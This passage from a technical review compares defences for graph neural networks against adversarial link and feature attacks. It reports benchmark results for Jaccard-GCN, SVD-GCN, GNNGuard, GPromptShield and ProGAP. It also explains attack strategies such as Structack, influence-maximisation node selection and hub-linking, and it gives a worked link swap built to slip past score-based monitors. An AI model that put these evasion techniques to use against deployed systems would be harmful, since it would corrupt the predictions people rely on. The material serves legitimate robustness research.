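| GCN | 83.10 | 76.69 | 38.44 | 74.53 | 72.59 | 44.32 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.39 | 81.02 | 64.56 | 74.82 | 73.60 | 72.53 |
| SVD-GCN | 77.97 | 75.67 | 45.92 | 70.32 | 71.30 | 45.28 |

Jaccard-GCN was 0.7 points less accurate than an undefended model on clean Cora, but 26 points more accurate under the heaviest attack. It lost no accuracy on clean Citeseer. SVD-GCN lost more than four points on each clean graph, and it was still less accurate than the undefended model when Metattack changed 5% of the links.

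Whether a defence is worth its loss in clean accuracy depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a defender expects either a clean Cora graph or one with 5% of its links changed. Jaccard-GCN loses 0.71 points of accuracy in the first case and gains 4.33 in the second, so it is worth using if the chance of an attack is above 0.71/(0.71 + 4.33), or about 14%. If the attack would change 25% of the links, the threshold falls to about 3%. For SVD-GCN, the threshold is 41% at the heaviest attack, and the filter is never worth using against an attack that changes 5% of the links. These thresholds assume the attacker ignores the filter. If the attacker adapts to it, the gain shrinks while the loss on the clean graph stays the same.

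Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among the defences they attacked on Cora ML, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. They warned that a trade-off might still appear with stronger defences.

Part of this pattern comes from the robustness score, RAUC, which measures the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network without links. This favours models that start with higher accuracy. Suppose the network without links reaches 60%, and two models each lose two percentage points of accuracy for every 1% of links changed. One starts at 80% and falls to 60% when 10% of links are changed, which gives an area of 100. The other starts at 84% and falls to 60% when 12% are changed, which gives an area of 144. Its score is 44% higher, although both models lose accuracy at the same rate.

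Their tuning also ruled out settings that gain robustness by sacrificing accuracy, and they compared different defences with one another. A badly designed filter can do poorly on both robustness and accuracy, as SVD-GCN did, which produces a positive correlation between the two across defences. Making a given filter stricter can still reduce accuracy, as Geisler and colleagues found when they lowered the Soft Median's temperature and Tao and colleagues found when they trained for larger certified margins.

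*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different trade-off. It tested GNNs, defended GNNs and language models on ten graphs whose nodes carry text. Models that held up well against attacks on the links tended to do badly against attacks on the text, and vice versa. Helped by a modern text encoder, GNNGuard was among the best models when an attacker changed 20% of the links after training. But it was notably weak when the attacker replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes, whereas a plain GCN held up well.

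Filtering out links between dissimilar nodes helps when the links are false, but does harm when a node's text is false. For example, suppose a node has three neighbours, all with the value +1, and an attacker alters the node's text so that its own value becomes −1. Averaging all four values with equal weight gives 0.5, which is still positive, like the neighbours' values. A filter that removes dissimilar neighbours would delete all three and leave −1.

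This result doesn't conflict with the one from 2022, because Lei and colleagues compared only models with similar clean accuracy and could hardly have found a trade-off among them. They wanted to keep models with higher clean accuracy from looking more robust than they were. They also chose strong attacks, because weak ones barely distinguish the models and leave a ranking that mostly follows clean accuracy. That effect would help produce the correlation Mujkanovic and colleagues found, at least at small attack budgets. Most of the 2025 tests also used attacks transferred from an undefended GCN, so GNNGuard's good results in those tests don't overturn its poor results against adaptive attacks.

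The evidence is consistent with the idea that a filter loses less clean accuracy when its rule matches the graph better. Jaccard-GCN removes few useful links from citation graphs, where papers that cite each other usually share words. SVD-GCN discards a large part of the structure whether or not the graph has been attacked. GPRGNN, trained against limited attacks, can keep most of what the links contribute. Neither a general law that robustness reduces accuracy nor a claim that it never does would explain these differences.

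### Who pays when a filter errs

The loss in clean accuracy is uneven across nodes, which an average over all test nodes doesn't show. Suppose a filter wrongly deletes each genuine link with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A paper with one link loses it 10% of the time, a paper with two links loses both 1% of the time, and a paper with five links loses all of them once in 100,000 cases. The model then has to rely on the paper's own words.

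Filters based on importance make this worse. PageRank roughly follows degree, so the links between poorly connected nodes get the lowest scores and are deleted first. Most of the filter's mistakes therefore affect the nodes that are harmed most by losing a link. A filter that compares features is weak instead on nodes with short or unusual text, which may share few words even with their genuine neighbours.

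Filtering can also lower clean accuracy on graphs with low homophily, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. The artificial graph in the tests by Gosch and colleagues has two classes, and any two nodes of different classes are about four times as likely to be linked as two nodes of the same class. About 81% of its links therefore join different classes, so a filter that removed every such link would delete most of the graph's genuine links.

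Links between nodes of different classes are also informative, since a node's neighbours then mostly show which class it does not belong to. Filters that assume homophily discard this information. Deng and colleagues found that SVD-GCN and GNNGuard did worse than an undefended model on real graphs with mostly such links. An ordinary GCN, which can only average over neighbours, reached 62.0% accuracy on the clean graph, while GPRGNN reached 86.5%.

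Learned weights are not a complete defence. The clearest trade-off in the set between robustness and clean accuracy is on Squirrel, a real graph with low homophily, where the links are hardest to use. GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD reached 33.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 15.8% for an undefended GCN, but its clean accuracy was 37.8%, four percentage points below the GCN's.

### PageRank against a random choice

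Filtering by importance also assumes that important nodes are more informative than unimportant ones. Work on graph in-context learning offers a test of this assumption without an attacker. In this setting, a pretrained model classifies a node without further training, using material in its prompt such as the text of neighbouring nodes or a few labelled examples. Prompt space is limited, which forces a choice of which nodes to include.

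In *LoGIC*, a paper on choosing example nodes, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that selecting them by PageRank had failed to beat random selection. The finding comes from *GraphICL* by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), who included at most six neighbours or examples in each prompt. With labelled examples from PubMed and no neighbours, the language model LLaMA 3 reached 90.87% accuracy using random examples and 90.26% using those ranked highest by PageRank.

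They also compared ways of choosing neighbours, averaging over many prompt designs.

| Accuracy by choice of neighbours (%) | Cora | PubMed | Amazon-Photo | Amazon-History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.45 | 67.25 | 50.30 | 40.13 |
| Highest PageRank | 68.40 | 67.16 | 46.66 | 38.10 |
| Most similar text | 68.76 | 67.63 | 59.06 | 41.97 |

PageRank made no difference on the two citation graphs and worsened results on the two shopping graphs. Choosing neighbours with similar text worked best on all four.

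One likely reason is that global PageRank does not depend on the node being classified, so it ranks the same few well-connected labelled examples first every time. Yang and colleagues instead used personalised PageRank to find labelled nodes close to those being classified. This tended to work best where linked nodes had similar labels, while examples spread more widely over the graph did better where linked nodes clearly tended to have different labels.

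These experiments used graphs that had not been attacked, so they measure how well PageRank finds informative nodes, not whether it resists manipulation. The results still weaken one argument for importance filters. If the best-connected neighbours that a filter keeps are no more informative than random ones, choosing them does not improve clean accuracy, and any benefit has to come from removing false links.

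### The accuracy available without links

A network that uses only a node's own features can't lose accuracy to a structural attack, since it never uses the links. To be useful, a filter must therefore be more accurate than this network, both on the clean graph and at every attack budget it is meant to withstand.

Some of the gains above look small by this standard. On the most heavily attacked Cora graph, Jaccard-GCN's 64.56% accuracy is 26 points above the GCN's, but only about two above the 62.12% that the other Jin group measured for a GCN without links. SVD-GCN's 45.92% is 16 points below the GCN without links.

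Certified robustness should also be compared with that of a network without links, whose correct predictions would all be certified automatically. When Gosch and colleagues certified their models on Citeseer by randomised smoothing, GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD made correct predictions that were provably safe from three added links for 69.1% of nodes, compared with 1.7% for a GCN. On ogbn-arxiv, training GPRGNN with a 10% budget doubled the number of link changes needed to push its accuracy below that of a network without links, which is better evidence that it still used the graph.

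Better text features are raising the accuracy that a network can reach without links. Sun and colleagues compared a GCN with such a network, first using simple word counts and then vectors from BERT, a language model from 2018. With BERT's vectors, the GCN's lead shrank from 14.9 points to 3.2 on PubMed and from 15.7 to 6.8 on ogbn-arxiv. On Cora, where BERT's vectors worked worse than word counts for the network without links, the lead grew from 13.5 points to 26.0. The lead is roughly the most that a perfect filter for that GCN could preserve, so a filter that helps a great deal on one graph may help very little on another.

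On PubMed, LLaMA 3 classified 91.94% of papers correctly from their text, without examples or links. The best GNN that Sun and colleagues trained on PubMed reached 90.18%, so even a filter that stopped every attack would have left it less accurate than LLaMA 3, which used no links and so could not be attacked through them. On Cora, LLaMA 3 reached only 66.24%, while the best GNN reached 88.93%.

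## Attacks that use importance scores, and the exposure of low-degree nodes

An attacker who can see a graph's links can compute its PageRank scores. Researchers have used such scores to design attacks that corrupt well-connected nodes, and others that add links between poorly connected ones.

### Choosing which nodes to corrupt

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) considers an attacker on a social network who can see the links but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker may corrupt 1% of the nodes, but none of the best-connected 10% (30% in a stricter version), because celebrity accounts are hard to hack. Corrupting a node means adding a fixed vector to its features, without changing any links.

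The attacker has to guess which nodes matter most. In a GCN that takes plain averages, the effect of node i's features on node j's output after L layers is roughly proportional to the chance that a random walk from j is at i after L steps. (This assumes that the σ step blocks every path through the network with the same probability.) Ma and colleagues add up these chances over all starting nodes:

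I(i) = Σ (M^L)(j, i).

Here M(j, i) is the probability of stepping from j to i, and the walker may also stay where it is. The score, called RWCS, is the expected number of walkers at i after a fixed number of steps if one walker starts at each node. It resembles PageRank, but with a fixed number of steps instead of the random jump. On the path a–b–c, the nodes' shares of the total RWCS after one step are 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28, compared with PageRank scores of 0.26, 0.49 and 0.26.

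In tests on Citeseer, corrupting the nodes with the highest RWCS raised the model's loss almost in proportion to the strength of the corruption, and choosing nodes by PageRank worked about as well. But the number of wrong predictions soon stopped rising. The table shows results on Cora for a GCN and for JK-Net, a deeper GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers.

| Accuracy on Cora after corrupting 1% of nodes (%) | Two-layer GCN | Seven-layer JK-Net |
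|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random nodes | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Highest RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| Corrected RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 |

Choosing nodes by PageRank harmed JK-Net less than choosing them at random. Ma and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. The top-scoring nodes tend to influence the same neighbours, and a model can misclassify each neighbour only once. The limit on degree may also matter. Among nodes with equal degree, PageRank favours those whose neighbours have few other links, so the influence of these nodes probably doesn't spread far.

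The corrected version lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on each node, then picks the node that appears on the most lists. It discards the lists that include that node, rules out its neighbours as later picks, and repeats. This lowered JK-Net's accuracy by 33.5 points.

A year later, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, gave the correction a firmer basis. Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few people to start a trend so that it spreads as widely as possible. In their version, the model misclassifies node j if the set S of corrupted nodes has enough total influence on it:

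Σ (M^L)(j, i) > θ(j), summed over i in S.

The threshold θ(j) is high if the model is confident about j or if the corruption has little effect on the relevant classes. The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so the method treats them as random. If they are uniformly distributed between 0 and a, the attacker should maximise the total influence on all nodes, capping the influence on each node at a.

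Suppose nodes p and q each have an influence of 0.3 on the same ten nodes, while r has an influence of 0.2 on ten others. If every threshold is 0.15, p and q together cause ten errors, but p and r cause twenty. RWCS picks p and q because it has no cap. With a cap of 0.15, q adds nothing once the attacker has chosen p, so the attacker picks r instead.

Greedy selection with this cap, or with a similar formula based on a normal distribution, beat every earlier strategy in 15 of 18 tests, though the gain over corrected RWCS was usually only a point or two. The attacker also needed less access to the attacked model, because the 2021 version took the corrupting vector from separately trained GCNs instead of the attacked model's average gradients, which the 2020 version had used.

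The attacks in both papers change features, which a defence that filters links can't repair. Influence spreads the same way in link attacks, since a false link lets a neighbour's genuine but misleading features reach the target along the same random walks. The diminishing returns should carry over too, since adding false links around nodes that the model already misclassifies gains little. Targeting well-connected nodes helps a feature attack because a corrupted node does more damage when it reaches more neighbours. That preference doesn't carry over to link attacks, because a false link does more damage when the target has fewer genuine links.

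### Links between unimportant nodes

Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, designed an attack for someone who sees the links but no features or labels. It only adds links, and it does so before training. With a budget of k links, it works as follows:

1. Score every node by a centrality measure, such as degree or PageRank, and take the 2k lowest.
2. Put the k lowest of these in one group and the other k in a second group.
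3. Pair each node in the first group with one in the second so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible, then link each pair.

Similarity here depends only on links. One version uses the shortest distance between two nodes, and another uses the density of links between their communities. A third uses Katz similarity, which counts paths of all lengths but gives short ones more weight. On Cora, a 5% budget is 253 links, so the attack changes the links of 506 nodes, about a fifth of the graph.

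The third step relies on homophily. Nodes in the same tightly linked community usually share a class, so a link between distant nodes is more likely to join nodes of different classes. The first step relies on GCN averaging, which gives a link less weight as either of its nodes gains links. Over several layers, the influence along a path also shrinks with the degree of every node it passes through.

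Suppose a target's only neighbour has four links, and an attacker links the target to a node that previously had one link. The false neighbour gets a weight of 0.33, the target itself 0.33 and the genuine neighbour 0.26, so the false neighbour has 36% of the total weight. If the target instead has 20 genuine neighbours with four links each, and the false neighbour previously had 20 links, the false neighbour's weight falls to 0.045, about 2% of the total.

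Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas by adding random links between groups of nodes. Links between low-degree nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy more than links between high-degree nodes, and links between distant nodes lowered it more than links between nearby ones. They then compared Structack with attacks that also use features and labels.

| Accuracy of a GCN trained with 5% of links changed (%) | Citeseer | Cora | Cora ML | Polblogs |
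|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Random links | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Structack, degree and Katz | 71.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 76.3 |
| Structack, PageRank and Katz | 71.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

On Cora ML and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, Structack did as well as Metattack or slightly better. On Cora it did about three-quarters of Metattack's damage, and on Citeseer it had almost no effect, while PGD lowered accuracy by eight points. Knowing the features and labels therefore still helps an attacker on some graphs. Structack's degree and PageRank versions differed by at most 0.6 points, as expected, since the two scores rank nodes in nearly the same order.

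Structack is also much faster than Metattack and PGD. Using degree and communities, it took three seconds on Cora, where Metattack took about eight minutes, and under two minutes on PubMed, where PGD took 26 hours.

But Structack is easier to notice. Hussain and colleagues compared the distributions of degrees and clustering coefficients before and after each attack. On Cora, a standard statistical test detected most versions of Structack once the budget exceeded 0.75% of links, whereas it did not detect PGD at budgets up to 7.5%. Such a test can show that someone has probably tampered with the graph, but it cannot identify the false links. It also needs a clean copy of the graph for comparison, and it could not distinguish an attack from ordinary growth in a changing network.

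An importance filter should remove Structack's links, since they join the nodes with the lowest scores in the graph. GCA, for example, drops such links most often. But Hussain and colleagues tested Structack only against an undefended GCN. The filter would also remove genuine links from nodes that have few of them. An attacker who expects a filter could choose slightly better-connected nodes, and one extra link is enough to raise a low score considerably.

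### How many links it takes

Whether low-degree nodes are more vulnerable depends on how one measures the attacker's budget. In their 2022 tests of seven defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose targets with between one and 25 links and set the budget as a share of each target's degree. They found that the number of changes needed to make a model misclassify a node was usually proportional to the node's degree.

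This may be because an attacker has to add as many links as the target already has before false neighbours make up half of its neighbours. That means adding two links for a paper with two, and 20 for a paper with 20. The first paper is therefore ten times as easy to attack if effort is measured in links, but no easier if it is measured as a share of the target's degree.

Global attacks, by contrast, caused errors about evenly across nodes of all degrees. This is surprising, because an attacker limited to a fixed number of edge changes should prefer nodes that take few changes to misclassify. One possible reason is that in a two-layer GCN a false link also affects nodes two steps away, some of them well connected. A poisoning attack also changes the trained weights, which all nodes share. Low-degree nodes are therefore the obvious weak point when an attack targets a single prediction, but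 protecting only those nodes would not stop an attack on overall accuracy.

### The benchmark of May 2026

In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark of targeted attacks, the attacker could change one to five links, whatever the target's degree. The benchmark covered six graphs, four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones, though some combinations took too long to run. Of its 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were for tuning the models and 98,960 were for measuring attacks.

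The seven attacks were Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, FGA, SGA, GOttack and L1D-RND, a baseline that Ngo and colleagues wrote themselves. FGA changes the links with the largest gradients, SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack narrows Nettack's search by using each node's position in small recurring patterns of links.

Earlier studies mostly followed Nettack's choice of 40 targets: the ten that the model classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, all classified correctly before the attack. They kept the two groups chosen by confidence, added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest, and picked only ten at random. Choosing some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rate by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 on PubMed.

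Even without a defence, the models misclassified the best-connected targets at an average rate of only 0.05 to 0.28. Ngo and colleagues also broke down the results of three of the strongest attacks by degree, when the changes were made after training.

| Targets misclassified, by number of links (%) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88 | 79 | 61 | 50 | 31 | 47 | 18 |
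| Citeseer | 84 | 71 | 47 | 26 | 35 | 19 | 1 |

The figures for ten links or more vary widely between runs, but the overall decline is clear and fits the 2022 result. Five changes are five times the degree of a node with one link, but only a third of the degree of a node with 15. The benchmark therefore shows that hubs resist a handful of changes, but it doesn't show whether they would resist an attacker whose budget grows with their degree.

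The new choice of targets has its own bias. The ten best-connected papers make up a fifth of the 50 targets but less than half a percent of Cora, where most papers have few links. Because the mixture is deliberate, the average over all the targets doesn't describe a typical paper. The breakdown by degree is much more useful for judging how exposed a particular node is.

Testing only nodes that the model first classifies correctly can also make a defence look better than it is. On Chameleon, a low-homophily network of Wikipedia pages, every attack on GNNGuard had a success rate of zero because GNNGuard had deleted all the links. The success rate doesn't show how many more nodes the model misclassified on the clean graph as a result.

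### A simple attack that links targets to hubs

L1D-RND uses no gradients and trains no stand-in model. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not the target's neighbours and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours and removes the link to the one with the largest total of feature values, summed over itself and its neighbours.

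Against undefended models on the three citation graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks. This makes sense for a GCN, which gives a hub little weight. But against defended models on the same graphs, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. Against GRAND, it had the highest success rate in 26 of 30 tests.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for the kinds of links that gradient-based attacks choose, so they miss simpler ones. In one comparison, a version of L1D-RND that only added links was often stronger than the full attack. This suggests that importance filters could be vulnerable, because they are most likely to keep links to hubs. The 2022 attacks on SVD-GCN also succeeded by linking to well-connected nodes.

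On ogbn-arxiv, only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest by far, causing a GCN to misclassify 37% of the targets with one change and 59% with five. The corresponding rates for L1D-RND were 16% and 37%.

### Why adaptive attacks seemed to matter less

Ngo and colleagues ran a fixed version of PR-BCD, which computed its changes against an ordinary GCN, and an adaptive version, which computed them against the defended model. The results differed only marginally. In 2022, by contrast, adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness of defences by 40% on average.

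"Adaptive" has different meanings in the two studies. Ngo and colleagues ran the same general-purpose attack on a different model, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence and worked around any step, such as pruning, that left a general-purpose attack without useful gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that simply running PGD on a defended model, though adaptive, might be a weak attack.

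The measurements differ too. The 40% figure covers global attacks as well as targeted ones with budgets of up to twice the target's degree. The benchmark reports the success of targeted attacks with at most five changes, which limits how large a difference could appear on well-connected targets. The direct comparison between the two versions of PR-BCD also used only 1,500 of the 98,960 attack runs.

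The results are compatible because an attacker who runs standard software on a defended model may gain little from knowing the defence, while one who spends a few days studying it can gain a lot. GNNGuard, for example, was the best defence in the benchmark, where a single change succeeded against only 5 to 6% of targets on the citation graphs, but attacks designed against it in 2022 removed most of that advantage.

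### Extra help for low-degree nodes

Ngo and colleagues recommend giving low-degree nodes priority when protecting a graph. Two defences, from 2025 and 2026, do something like this. They treat low-degree nodes as needing help, whereas an importance filter treats those nodes' links as less trustworthy.

*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a GNN that has already been trained on clean graphs and keeps its weights fixed. To adapt it to a new task, the user trains a small vector, called a prompt, and adds it to the nodes' features. The user has only a few labels, often five per class, and if the new graph has been attacked, a single prompt for all nodes is trained on misleading examples.

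GPromptShield's first method learns three prompts for different groups of nodes. The first is for nodes with fewer links than a chosen threshold. The second is for nodes with low "node centrality similarity", which is the average similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours and doesn't measure centrality. The third is for nodes at either end of a link that a separate detector flags as suspicious. A node in several groups gets a weighted combination of their prompts. During tuning, the method also removes links between nodes with dissimilar representations.

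The second method, which doesn't use degree, trains a network that ignores links, takes the network's most confident predictions as extra labels, and uses those labels to learn an ordinary prompt.

| Accuracy with five labels per class (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, Metattack 25% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, Metattack 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPT, an earlier prompt method | 67.8 | 43.2 | 61.7 | 46.9 |
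| GPF-plus, an earlier prompt method | 63.4 | 39.5 | 75.2 | 51.9 |
| GPromptShield, three prompts | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| GPromptShield, extra labels | 68.9 | 68.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |

Both methods lost almost no accuracy under attack on Cora, while the earlier ones lost about 24 points. On clean Citeseer, however, both were more than 12 points behind GPF-plus. Under attack, the method without degree or feature groups also did better than the three prompts on both graphs.

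The degree prompt, which is meant to help low-degree nodes, seems to contribute little. When Song and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by half a point on average across eight tests, with changes ranging from −3.2 to +2.2 points. Removing the feature-similarity prompt lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average. As in the earlier comparisons of filters, features were more useful than link counts.

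Song and colleagues also tested what they call adaptive attacks, using altered graphs from the 2022 collection, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had built to defeat four other defences. These attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary transfer attacks, but none was designed to defeat GPromptShield. An attacker who adapted to GPromptShield could exploit its degree threshold. For example, if the extra prompt goes to nodes with fewer than three links, adding one false link to a two-link node would stop it from receiving the prompt.

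*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ProGAP, a method that uses prompts to find and delete false links. ProGAP first attacks a large graph with PGD, then trains a detector to distinguish the inserted links from the original ones. The detector combines a score from a GCN with the similarity of the two nodes' features. The detector's weights stay fixed when the user applies it to a new graph.

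On the new graph, ProGAP picks out nodes with low degree and nodes whose features differ from their neighbours'. It counts a degree as low if it is below

mean degree − H · (standard deviation of the degrees),

where H is the average feature similarity of linked nodes. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and H = 0.2, the threshold is 3. With H = 0.8 it would be zero, and no node would count as low-degree. The method then looks for nodes whose links lead mostly to these vulnerable nodes, because the effects of an attack can spread through them. It adds learned prompts to their features, which help the detector judge their links, and removes any link with a low score.

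Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP improved on earlier defences by 1% to 9% and outperformed them in 78% of the scenarios tested. On PubMed it took 10 seconds, compared with 23 for the method it replaced. These gains are for the complete system, which also uses features, a trained detector and extra labels, so they don't show how much the focus on low-degree nodes contributed.

### Changing links without moving the scores

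A defender who instead monitors the importance scores for shifts might miss an attack designed to leave them almost unchanged. *NetFense* (Hsieh and Li, 2021) protects privacy by changing a few links so that a GNN can no longer reliably infer a private attribute, while a second, public label remains easy to predict. To keep the changes inconspicuous, it gives priority to links that it can alter with little effect on personalised PageRank scores. An attacker could use the same selection rule.

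Importance scores can reveal little about an attack. For example, suppose a target node s links to a, c and e. Node a also links to c and e, as does a fifth node, b, which has no link to s. The attacker replaces the link between s and a with one between s and b. The new graph has the same shape as the old one, with a and b swapped.

| Personalised PageRank from s, α = 0.15 | s | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
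| Before | 0.314 | 0.197 | 0.108 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| After | 0.314 | 0.108 | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.191 |

The list of scores is the same apart from the order, and so are the lists of degrees, eigenvector centralities and ordinary PageRank scores. A monitor that checks only the distribution of scores therefore can't detect the change. The change can still have a large effect on the model. If b has the value −1 and all the other nodes have +1, the target's weighted sum in a GCN layer falls from 1 to 0.5.

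Exact matches of this kind are probably rare in real graphs, and under homophily two nodes with the same neighbours usually belong to the same class. But the attacker needs only an approximate match that changes the scores little enough to pass for ordinary variation. To notice the swap in the example, a defender would have to track each node's score or compare the features of a and b.
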